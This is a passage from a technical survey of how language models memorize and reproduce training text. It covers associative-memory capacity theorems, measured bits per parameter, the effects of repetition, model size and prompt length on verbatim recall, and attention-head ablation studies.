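- Every other pair adds the product of two small overlaps, or about 1/*d*. There are about *P* of these with random signs, so together they come to about √*P*/*d*.

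A third contribution, from the overlap between the right and wrong values, is about *n*/√*d*. It is small next to *n*, and the calculation ignores it. The noise in a wrong score then has a standard deviation of √(1/*d* + *P*/*d*²). But the right answer must beat the highest of about *P* wrong scores, and the highest of *P* draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln *P*) standard deviations above the average. The model therefore recalls the pair when

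$$n>\sqrt{2\ln P}\,\sqrt{\frac1d+\frac{P}{d^2}}$$

For a million pairs, √(2 ln *P*) is 5.26, which gives these results:

| *d* | Standard deviation of the noise | Threshold for *n* | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 5,300 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1 |

The right score also has some noise, so recall at the threshold is likelier than not but far from certain.

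In this model, repeating a pair improves its recall only if the pair becomes more frequent relative to the rest of the data. If every pair appeared six times, the signal and the noise would both grow sixfold, and the model would recall no more than before. Repetition helps more in real training, because later passes mostly correct the model's remaining errors. In other ways, the calculation overestimates recall. The openings of real texts are not random vectors, and many are similar. Reproducing a 50-token continuation also requires 50 correct recalls in a row.

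The noise here is smaller than in the calculation by Zhong and colleagues in the first section, where the noise-to-signal ratio was proportional to *P*/*d*. That ratio describes the error in the whole returned vector. Comparing the vector with a fixed list of possible answers picks up only about 1/*d* of that error, so a matrix that chooses among known tokens can hold on the order of *d*² pairs, while Hopfield's original network, which reproduces a whole pattern, holds on the order of *d*.

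### Capacity theorems for matrices and MLP layers

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of facts a matrix can store is proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. They assumed that the input and output vectors are random and fixed, and that every input has a different output. If inputs can share outputs, capacity can be as low as *d*. Their proof uses the plain sum of outer products, which one step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces.

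They proved a similar result for MLP layers, and then for a one-layer transformer that has to find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the right answer. The transformer can reach perfect accuracy if either its attention parameters or its MLP parameters are roughly in proportion to the number of facts. An attention layer's value matrices can therefore hold the facts just as an MLP layer can. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to predict where a trained model stores a text, because the theorem allows either location.

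In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the exact capacity limit for a *d* × *d* matrix and random vectors with bell-curve entries. For large *d*, some choice of weights almost certainly recalls all *P* pairs if *P* ln *P*/*d*² is below 1/2, and no choice does if it is above 1/2. Setting the weights to the plain sum of outer products is reliable only up to 1/8. With *d* = 1,000, these limits are about 46,500 and 13,200 pairs. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same two constants, 1/2 and 1/8, with methods from statistical physics, using a simplified problem in which each input has its own separate list of wrong answers.

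The toy calculation also gives 1/2 if every pair appears once, but only for a typical pair. In a plain sum, crosstalk raises some right scores and lowers others, and among thousands of pairs it lowers a few by a lot. Barnfield and colleagues solve this by reserving a small share of each vector's entries. They store all the pairs in the other entries, find the pairs whose right answer wins by too little, and use the reserved entries to strengthen only those. Trained matrices achieve something similar. Giorlandino and colleagues found that below the limit, the right scores lie close together just above the highest wrong scores, so the matrix wastes little capacity on raising right scores higher than necessary.

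Choosing one of *P* answers takes log₂ *P* bits of information, so the two limits equal 0.72 and 0.18 bits per parameter. Smaller matrices can store more bits per parameter. The formula converges slowly, and the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained stored more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the estimate for *d* = 1,000 from 46,500 pairs to about 67,000.

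A matrix loaded past this limit still retains some information about its pairs. Barnfield and colleagues also give a formula for how many pairs a matrix can hold if the right answer only has to be near the top of the ranking. By this formula, a matrix with *d* = 1,000 could keep the right answer in the top 1% of candidates for nearly all of about 123,000 pairs. This resembles the difference between memorization and extraction, since an overloaded memory can still rank the right token much better than chance even though greedy decoding would miss it.

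*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to vectors that are not evenly spread. It showed that an MLP layer is mathematically equivalent to a sum of stored pairs with a more elaborate measure of similarity between keys. With evenly spread vectors, an MLP layer with *w* parameters can store about *w*/ln *w* facts. When keys or values are clustered, the gap between the right answer's score and the other answers' scores shrinks, so the layer can store fewer facts. Passages with similar openings and different continuations should therefore be harder to store than distinctive ones.

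Garcia and colleagues also inserted a trained MLP layer into a small transformer. On its own, the layer could recall all its facts if each right answer scored even slightly higher than the wrong ones. The complete transformer needed a larger margin because its attention supplied imprecise queries. A model can therefore store a fact in its weights without being able to use it in every context.

### Square roots and exponentials

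Other results seem to imply a much higher capacity. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer can memorize the next token for *P* sequences with only about √*P* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that this is close to the minimum. A million sequences would need on the order of 1,000 parameters. The proof assumes that different token vectors are well separated and uses a transformer with about √*P* layers.

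Numerical precision explains this. Nichani and colleagues point out that such constructions need about √*P* bits in each parameter. In the example, 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each add up to a million bits, so using fewer parameters saves no storage. Language models commonly use 16-bit numbers, and 1,000 of those hold only 16,000 bits. They add that gradient descent cannot learn these constructions at ordinary precision, whereas a coarsely rounded version of their own matrix still works.

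Kajitsuka and Sato also considered a task closer to reproducing a text, in which the model must produce a label for every token. For sequences of *L* tokens, the requirement rises to about √(*LP*) parameters. They conclude that attention can identify a sequence efficiently and that the bottleneck is the MLP, which has to attach the right label to each token. This fits the roles that *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* proposes for attention and MLP layers.

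Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported an experimental result that looks even more favourable. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and searched for the narrowest model that could learn every fact. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width was about

$$d=2.756\,\ln(P+80.6)-10.09$$

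so capacity grew exponentially with width. The largest dataset needed a width of only about 19.

A model of that width has 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, the list of vectors that represent tokens. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table. Every entity in the experiment had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset and eventually made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets.

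Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 by using more relations. The embedding table shrank, and the required width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all parameters, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so the large change in width mostly reflects where the model kept the information. The exponential capacity of modern Hopfield networks also depends on what one counts. It compares the number of patterns with the length of each pattern and leaves out the stored list of patterns, which grows with each new pattern.

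| Result | Parameters needed for *P* facts | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | About *P*, times logarithmic factors | Spread over all parameters at ordinary precision |
| Kajitsuka and Sato | About √*P* | In parameters with about √*P* bits each |
| Basareh and colleagues | About (ln *P*)², without embeddings | Mostly in an embedding table that grows with *P* |

### What training finds

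The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Basareh and colleagues' results depended heavily on how they trained their models. They processed the whole dataset at every step, made up to 40,000 passes over it and tuned about six training settings. When they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step), the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow faster than the number of facts. Extra layers helped less than proportionally, although the deeper models might have improved with more training.

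The facts may also be hard to pick out of their context. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first few steps of gradient descent on a task where one marked token in a sequence determines the answer and the rest are irrelevant. With short sequences, training achieved nearly the best possible capacity. With long ones, the model needed more parameters or more examples, because the irrelevant tokens added noise to the updates. Training in a simplified model by Nichani and colleagues also went through a stage in which the model had learned which answers suit a relation but did not use the subject, so it might name any capital when asked for France's.

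Spare capacity does not guarantee memorization either. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) studies grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can handle unseen ones. Small transformers were trained on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models with more than enough capacity to memorize the training examples learned the general rule without a separate memorization phase. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorizing random answers became as fast as learning the rule.

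The number of training passes needed for memorization rose steeply as the data took up more of the model's capacity. It was about 12.1 × exp(11.1*f*), where *f* is the information in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity. A dataset that used a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes, and one that used four tenths took about 1,000. These were tiny models trained on random labels, so the numbers won't carry over to language models. But the results show that a limit measured after thousands of passes can greatly overstate what a model retains from a few.

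### Measured bits per parameter

Four experiments express capacity in the same unit, but they count different things:

| Experiment | What the models memorized | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models* | Facts in synthetic biographies | 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Strings of random tokens | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random three-part facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
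| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, and it held even after they rounded the weights to 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Basareh and colleagues note that models reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100.

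Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorization as compression. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and a model can't predict any of them without memorizing. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, describing the string with the model's help takes 64 bits, so the model has memorized the other 640. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the dataset and increased the number of strings until the total stopped growing.

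The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. Morris and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds because gradient descent may not find the best weights.

Their method counts partial memory, which helps explain why their figure is the highest. Basareh and colleagues required the correct object to come first for every fact and counted only the information in the object. Song and Ye likewise counted only one label per example, although the model also had to tell the random inputs apart. The models in *Physics of Language Models* also had to learn the language of the biographies.

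Song and Ye's training settings probably lowered their result further. They used strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. They trained for at most 5,000 passes, and their capacity tests used models with only about 5,500 to 20,700 parameters. They present 0.785 as what their setup achieved, not as an upper limit for transformers. It is close to the theoretical 0.72 for a single matrix, but probably by coincidence.

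*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the general range and uses models' factual knowledge to estimate their size when their parameter counts are not public. It also cites an estimate by Lu and others that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes. Basareh and colleagues consider such estimates too pessimistic, because recall in that study was still improving at up to 1,000 passes.

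### A budget for a large model

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the 15 trillion training tokens that Morris and colleagues cite for a recent Llama model, that capacity would be about 0.017 bits per token, or 0.84 bits for a 50-token passage. This estimate extrapolates from models thousands of times smaller, but even ten times the capacity would be less than 10 bits per passage.

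Capacity predicts some averages well. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. As the dataset grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it almost equalled the share for unseen passages, so the remaining extractions were due to the text being predictable rather than memorized. They also used a formula based on the ratio of model capacity to dataset size to predict how well a simple test could distinguish training passages from unseen ones. The test uses how well the model predicts each passage, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, much larger than the models used to derive the formula, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for three dataset sizes and observed 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The formula implies that the test should fail on an average passage from a modern language model's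 training data.

A model can store some texts in much more detail than the average text. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, which it could not have done if its capacity were divided equally among all the passages in its training data.

Suppose that a good model needs 3 bits per token to store ordinary text, a perplexity of 8. The full capacity would then hold 84 billion tokens, which is less than 0.6% of the training data but equal to 840,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each. In practice, grammar and general knowledge would use some of this space. The model therefore can't memorize everything, but it has room for any particular book, so a company that wants to know whether its model kept one contract learns almost nothing from the total.

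## Why repetition, model size and prompt length raise verbatim recall

A model's ability to reproduce a passage depends heavily on how many copies were in the training data, how large the model is, and how much of the passage the prompt contains. Recall from an associative memory should depend on the same three factors, so they are a good test of the theories on real text.

### Three trends measured in 2022

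Carlini and colleagues measured these effects in GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of web pages, books and code. Because a random sample of the Pile would contain almost no passages with hundreds of copies, the researchers grouped passages by length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, and drew 1,000 from each group. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those 50 exactly.

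All three trends were log-linear, meaning that multiplying model size, the number of copies or prompt length by a fixed factor added a fixed amount to the share of passages extracted. A tenfold increase in model size raised that share by 19 percentage points, and a straight line fitted the four models almost perfectly. The share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Longer prompts raised it from 33% to 65%, as described in the first section.

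Better general prediction does not explain the effect of size. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, completed 6%. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly any better than small ones.

Recall rates are much lower for ordinary text. In a uniform random sample of 1,000-token passages, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7%, the smallest 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model 2%. The trend for size also cannot continue indefinitely, because a line that starts at 40% for 1.3 billion parameters and gains 19 points per tenfold increase would reach 100% at just under 2 trillion parameters.

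### How far the trends carry over

Carlini and colleagues repeated the tests on other models. Model size had a similar effect in all of them, but the effect of the number of copies varied. T5 models, which fill in blanks instead of continuing a text, recalled passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196. Most of the passages in the first group were mainly whitespace.

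Removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorization, except for heavily repeated passages. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, a model trained without exact repeats memorized 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on everything. Above about 100 copies, removing duplicates did not help, probably because the filter had missed many near-duplicates. What a model was trained on can also matter more than its size. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters, whose deduplicated training data only partly overlapped with the Pile, reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model.

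*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compares 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues prompted each model with 32 tokens from its own training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. Larger models memorized more in every family, but rates differed up to 100-fold between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, memorized nearly 10% of its sample, while the first generation of OLMo had the lowest rate. OLMo 3 memorized a smaller share than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

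They call the growth with size nearly log-linear, but they plot both size and memorization on logarithmic scales. A straight line on such a plot means that each tenfold increase in size multiplies memorization by a fixed factor, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that it adds a fixed number of percentage points. The counts for Pythia, a family of open models also trained on the Pile, fit neither rule well:

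| Models | Increase in parameters | Increase in memorized sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million to 1 billion | 6-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Pythia, 1 billion to 12 billion | 12-fold | 1.3-fold |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion to 32 billion | 32-fold | 2.5-fold |

The three factors can partly replace one another. Within a model family, larger models memorized text made up of rarer tokens and usually needed less of the prompt. Pythia and StarCoder models often needed only 16 or fewer of the original 32 prompt tokens to produce the same continuation. In several families, however, the share of the prompt needed did not fall further between about 7 and 13 billion parameters.

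### Directions and shapes

Associative memory theory predicts the direction of all three trends. More copies strengthen a stored pair relative to the crosstalk from other pairs. A larger weight matrix has less crosstalk, and a longer prompt matches the stored key more fully.

The log-linear shape is harder to explain. In the previous section's crosstalk calculation, recall of any one text jumps from unlikely to likely once it has enough copies, so its curve is close to a step. A collection of texts can still produce a gradual slope if their thresholds vary widely. Suppose a third of texts need between 1 and 10 copies, another third between 10 and 100, and the rest between 100 and 1,000. The model would then recall a third of the texts with 10 copies, two thirds of those with 100, and all of those with 1,000, which is a log-linear trend. Thresholds surely vary, because some texts are easy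 to predict and others have near-duplicates with different endings. But the theory does not predict how widely they vary, so the shape may reflect the variety of the texts as much as the way the model stores them.

For an overloaded matrix with *d* rows and *P* stored pairs, the calculation predicts that the number of copies needed is roughly proportional to √*P*/*d*. The matrix has *d*² parameters, so with *P* fixed, ten times as many parameters should cut the number of copies needed by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

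*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) has data for a rough check. The median frequency of the passages memorized by Pythia models was 4 per 100,000 training sequences at 160 million parameters, 1 at 2.8 billion and 0.9 at 6.9 billion. The first drop is 4-fold, against a predicted 4.2-fold, and the second is 1.1-fold, against a predicted 1.6-fold. The first match may be luck, since the median is only a stand-in for the threshold.

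A simple estimate suggests that a short prompt should be enough to identify a passage in the training data. Fifty tokens of the Pile average 127 characters, so the dataset contains roughly 325 billion tokens, and identifying one position among them takes about 38 bits. If each token of ordinary text carries about 3 bits, 13 tokens should usually be enough. This agrees with the finding that half of a 32-token prompt is often sufficient, but it doesn't explain why recall improves between 50 and 450 tokens. The model may use only part of the identifying information in its prompt. The extra text may also make the continuation easier to predict by establishing its subject and format, which would also help a model with no stored copy of the passage.

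### Adding new text to Pythia's training

Passages with many copies are often licences, templates or boilerplate, so they differ from rare passages in other ways besides frequency. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the number of copies. They took checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of Pythia models and continued the training twice, once on the original data and once with new sequences inserted at regular intervals. The model trained only on the original data served as the control.

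The inserted texts were 100 sequences of 256 tokens, published after the Pile was compiled, and a copy of each with its tokens shuffled. The researchers prompted the models with excerpts of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest exact continuation.

A single exposure had little effect. After training on a text once, in a batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row, and about 5 for shuffled text. Real pretraining would probably have even less effect, because it used batches of 1,024 examples and about half the learning rate.

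Many passages that seem to have been memorized from one copy have another explanation. Of the passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized in its original training, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues examined the other 6% by hand:

| Type of passage | Share |
|---|---|
| Templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt | 54% |
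| Variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| Patterns such as numbered lists | 17% |
| Combinations of common phrases | 8% |

In these cases, the count had missed near-copies, or a checkpoint from before the passage appeared could already produce it or something very close.

Huang and colleagues started from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps and found that the longest memorized stretch grew with each later checkpoint, given the same number of exposures. Size also helped. The model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized longer stretches after 20 exposures than the one with 160 million did after 40. One reason is that a better language model can already predict more of the text, so it has less to store. In one test, the control model correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens in the memorized sequences, although it had never seen them.

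That cannot be the whole explanation, because later checkpoints were also better at memorizing shuffled text, where grammar and meaning help little. This improvement suggests that models learn something during training that helps them memorize almost any text. Shuffled text was still harder to memorize than the original in all but one of the comparisons at the lower insertion rate.

### Many cues for one text

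Huang and colleagues also examined what triggers recall of a memorized sequence. While a model was producing one, they replaced the internal vector of a single prompt token at a single layer with a vector from random text. Many generated tokens stayed the same whichever vector was replaced, and their share grew as the sequence went on. This suggests that no single place in the prompt held the cue for the entire sequence. Some dependencies followed grammar, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one. In text without a clear structure, tokens depended more on rare tokens in the prompt.

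A further test moved internal vectors from the model that had memorized the text into the control model. This could make the control model produce the next one or two tokens of the sequence, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers also worked when the control model processed the vectors with its own weights. Those weights came from ordinary language training, so recalling the memorized text relied on general language-modeling computations. The main exceptions were a few attention and MLP layers near the bottom of the network, where the two models differed more. These layers probably hold some of the memorized content.

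These results are hard to explain with theories that treat a whole training text as one attractor. They are easier to explain with a key-value memory that stores many small steps, because each new token becomes part of the cue for the next. If memory works this way, blocking one prompt will not block the text, since other prompts can lead into the same sequence partway through.

### Do larger models memorize faster?

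Larger models can hold more text because they have more storage capacity, but capacity doesn't explain why they should need fewer exposures to each text. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They counted how many passes over the data each model needed before its top prediction was right for 90% of the training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes, even at the same learning rate. Larger models also forgot less of a new batch of text after a single exposure. Recall fell quickly in all the models, then levelled off at a higher level in the larger ones. Tirumala and colleagues did not fully explain these results.

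Their measure also counts tokens that a model could have guessed without seeing the text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by fine-tuning Llama and Gemma models on documents about invented events, mixed with ordinary web text. The models almost never reproduced the last 50 tokens of a document exactly before fine-tuning, and almost never did so for similar documents left out of the training data. Exact recall of the training documents rose with each pass, and larger models fitted them faster. This supports the finding on speed, although larger models may still be better at predicting invented news stories in general.

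Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that their Pythia results contradict Tirumala and colleagues on memorization speed but confirm that larger models forget less.

Tirumala and colleagues also tested something like a memory address. When they put a unique document number before each training passage, a 125-million-parameter model memorized the passages faster. Part of the gain came from adding the numbers to the vocabulary, which made the model slightly larger, but using them as labels helped further. Models also memorized nouns and numerals sooner than verbs and adjectives, perhaps because nouns and numerals identify a passage as the document numbers do.

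A distinctive opening makes a text easier to find, but the model must still store the continuation. Shuffled text is hard to memorize even though its openings are highly distinctive, because random word order takes more bits to store than normal prose.

### Memorizing random strings

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* studies transformers trained on 100,000 strings of 100 random bits each, instead of language. The string of rank *k* appears with a probability proportional to 1/*k*, a Zipfian distribution like that of words in a language. The most common string would appear about 4 million times over the 200,000 steps of the longer training runs, and the rarest about 40 times.

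The experiments used standard 12-layer transformers and simpler ones with a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. A string counted as memorized once the model correctly predicted 90% of its bits, averaged over all positions. Even a model with perfect recall could not reliably predict the first few bits, because they are not enough to identify the string.

The number of memorized strings grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 0.5 bits per parameter for the one-layer models and 1 for the others. These figures are lower than most of those in the previous section. The test counts only fully remembered strings, and the loss was still falling slowly when training ended.

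Rarer strings needed fewer presentations before the models memorized them. The number fell with rarity *k* as *k* to the power −*α*, where *α* was about 0.7 for the 12-layer models and 0.85 for the one-layer models. A string ten times as rare therefore needed about a fifth as many presentations in the 12-layer models and about a seventh as many in the one-layer models. Within each kind of model, the exponent was the same for all sizes, but the decline continued to rarer strings in larger models.

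Rare strings usually pass the 90% mark later in training, so the model may be getting better at memorizing as it goes along. The paper calls this meta-memorization. If *r*(*t*) is the number of bits that a presentation adds at step *t*, *pₖ* is the probability of drawing string *k*, and *τₖ* is the step at which the model has memorized it, then

$$p_k\sum_{t\le\tau_k}r(t)\approx 100$$

The expected number of presentations by step *τₖ* is *pₖτₖ*, and since *pₖ* is proportional to 1/*k*, *τₖ* must grow as *k* to the power 1 − *α*. If *r*(*t*) grows as *t* to the power *β*, both conditions hold only when

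$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

This gives a *β* of about 2.3 for the 12-layer models and 5.7 for the one-layer models. Doubling the training time would multiply the memorization rate by 5 in the first case and by about 50 in the second, so small errors in *α* matter a lot.

The declining counts are not strong evidence by themselves. If a network learned nothing for a long time and then memorized every string at the same moment, rare strings would have had fewer presentations by then, and *α* would be exactly 1. The measured values are not far from 1.

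In a second, more convincing experiment, a completely new set of random strings replaced the old one after 40,000 steps. Accuracy fell to chance, as expected, but then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start, for both common and rare strings. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation.

At 3 bits per token, 100 bits equal about 33 tokens of ordinary text, well above the 12 tokens that a much larger Pythia model retained from one exposure. The comparison is loose because the small model was trained only to memorize strings of this kind, and it learned only some of the new strings that quickly.

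### Attention as the address, the MLP as the store

Researchers used the component swap in one-layer models to test which part improves. They saved a model just before the training strings changed and again at the end of training, when it had memorized the new strings and lost the old ones. They then combined the final attention weights with the earlier MLP weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old strings better than chance, although its attention weights came from a model that could no longer recall them.

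So the old MLP held at least part of the string-specific content, and the new attention weights could still address it. But recall was only better than chance, not full. The old attention weights may have stored some of the content, or the new ones may have drifted and no longer sent exactly the signals the old MLP needed. Testing the opposite hybrid, with the old attention and the new MLP, would help separate these possibilities.

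Other tests support the same split between the roles of attention and the MLP. A linear classifier could use the output of the model's attention layer to identify strings that the model had never trained on, with an accuracy above 80% from early in training. When the classifier used the MLP's output, its accuracy stayed below 50% and later declined. Individual heads had learned to attend to particular positions in the string, whatever position the model was predicting, so the MLP received similar information about a string's identity at each step.

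In the most direct test, researchers copied the model at points throughout training, froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its MLPs on unseen strings. Later copies learned better, as did copies whose attention output made the strings easier to tell apart. Models whose attention weights were set to zero from the start failed to learn. Huang and colleagues similarly found that a Pythia model could still memorize inserted text with its attention heads frozen.

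### A dense associative memory with a bottleneck

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* turns this division into a small mathematical model. A dense associative memory, which is another name for the kind of memory behind modern Hopfield networks, holds a list of recent training strings. Attention describes the visible part of the current string with only *H* numbers, one per head, where *H* is much smaller than the length of the string. This is the bottleneck. If *q* is that short description and *φ_μ* is the equally short key of stored string *μ*, the memory gives each stored string the weight

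$$\pi_\mu=\frac{\exp(\eta\,q\cdot\varphi_\mu)}{\sum_\nu\exp(\eta\,q\cdot\varphi_\nu)}$$

where *η* is the inverse temperature. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is the total weight of the stored strings that have a 1 in that position.

For example, if three stored strings have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first and third continue with a 1, the model predicts a 1 with probability 0.8. With more heads, the descriptions of different strings overlap less, so the right string gets more of the weight.

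The formula is the same softmax lookup as in a Hopfield account of attention, but here the stored patterns are training strings instead of tokens in the prompt. Gradient descent adjusts only how the model computes the query and keys. The model adds the strings directly to the list and removes the oldest ones when the list is full.

This model reproduces the main result of the switch. Accuracy on a new set of strings starts at chance and rises faster than it did the first time, and the recovery is steeper with more heads. In a variant trained to identify the correct stored string, the researchers froze the query and key weights after the switch, and accuracy still returned to about its earlier level. The model had learned a way of addressing strings that also worked for ones it had never seen. On this account, size might increase speed as well as capacity because a larger transformer can pass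 more information from attention to the MLP.

The small model leaves out an important part of the problem. It stores every string perfectly after one presentation, so only the addressing can improve. In a real transformer, gradient descent also has to write the string into the MLP despite crosstalk from everything else, and the small model cannot be used to test whether that step becomes more efficient. Its list was also never short of space, since it had room for 3,000 strings in the simulations and the training set contained 500.

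The theory also doesn't derive the exponents of 0.7 and 0.85, which are fits to the data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* leaves calculating them from quantities such as the number of heads to future work. They may also depend on the 90% threshold, the length of the strings, the optimizer and the learning rate. The transformers were small, and some of the largest failed to converge at the fixed learning rate.

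The strings are also equally distinctive and equally hard to compress, so only how often a string appears makes it easier to memorize than another. Real documents differ in all these respects, and a theory would have to account for those differences to predict which of two documents with the same number of copies a model will reproduce.

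## Removing and reading attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia

The component swap in the previous section suggests that attention heads supply the address of a stored text. If they do, switching off some of a trained model's heads should reduce the number of training sequences it reproduces. Researchers can test this, and can also leave the model intact and examine which tokens its heads attend to while it reproduces training text.

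### Capacity theorems for attention heads

Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, proved how many examples a single attention layer can memorize without an MLP. An example consists of a context of *ℓ* tokens, a query vector and one required output. If the layer has *h* heads, and its keys and queries have *dₖ* entries, then some choice of weights gives the right output for

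$$P=h\,(\min(\ell,d_k)-1)+1$$

examples. The theorem assumes that *ℓ* is smaller than the dimension of the token vectors. It also assumes that the token vectors in each context are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), as is any set of *ℓ* query vectors.

The proof adds heads one at a time, and each handles min(*ℓ*, *dₖ*) − 1 new examples. It relies on saturation, where a softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, to keep each new head from interfering with the examples that earlier heads handle.

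Each layer of GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 25 heads with keys of 64 entries. With 32 tokens of context, the formula gives 25 × 31 + 1 = 776 examples. Removing ten heads lowers this to 466.

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, raised the guarantee to *hdₖ* + *d* examples, where *d* is the dimension of the token vectors, and removed the limit on context length. For the same GPT-2-XL layer, the guarantee would be 3,200 examples. They also trained small attention-only models to predict the correct next token for all 2,500 pairs from a 50-token vocabulary. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of heads, and faster than the theorem guarantees.

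The theorems alone don't imply that fewer heads mean less memorization, though that is the natural prediction. They guarantee a minimum, and a layer with fewer heads might still memorize more than its minimum. They also don't show which examples a trained model will memorize. Mahdavi and colleagues distinguish their subject, fitting a set of labelled examples, from associative memory, which retrieves a pattern from a cue.

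The number of heads may not be the right quantity to measure. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied how many "which token should attend to which" relations one layer can store. The total key dimension *hdₖ* must grow roughly in proportion to the number of relations divided by *d*. Splitting a fixed total key dimension among more heads helps because it reduces interference between relations. Adler cautions that bounds for this task and bounds for memorization don't directly imply each other.

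Earlier researchers found that they could remove many heads from a trained transformer with little loss, which Adler interprets as a sign of spare capacity. Those heads might contribute nothing to recall, or they might store the details of particular texts.

### Switching off 729 heads

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed such redundant heads and counted what was left of the model's verbatim recall. They attached a gate to every head, which multiplies the head's output by 1 or 0, and kept all the model's weights fixed. Each gate is open when a trainable number *α* is positive. All gates start open, and training then minimizes

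$$\max(0,\;L_{\text{gated}}-L_{\text{orig}}-\ln r)+\lambda\sum_{\text{heads}}\sigma(\alpha)$$

where *L* is the average loss on a benchmark text, with and without the gates, and *σ* is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 with *α*. They set *r* to 1, so the first term is zero as long as the gated model predicts the text at least as well as the intact one. The second term rewards closing gates. Because *λ* is 0.0001, a head roughly has to lower the loss by more than 0.0001 to be worth keeping.

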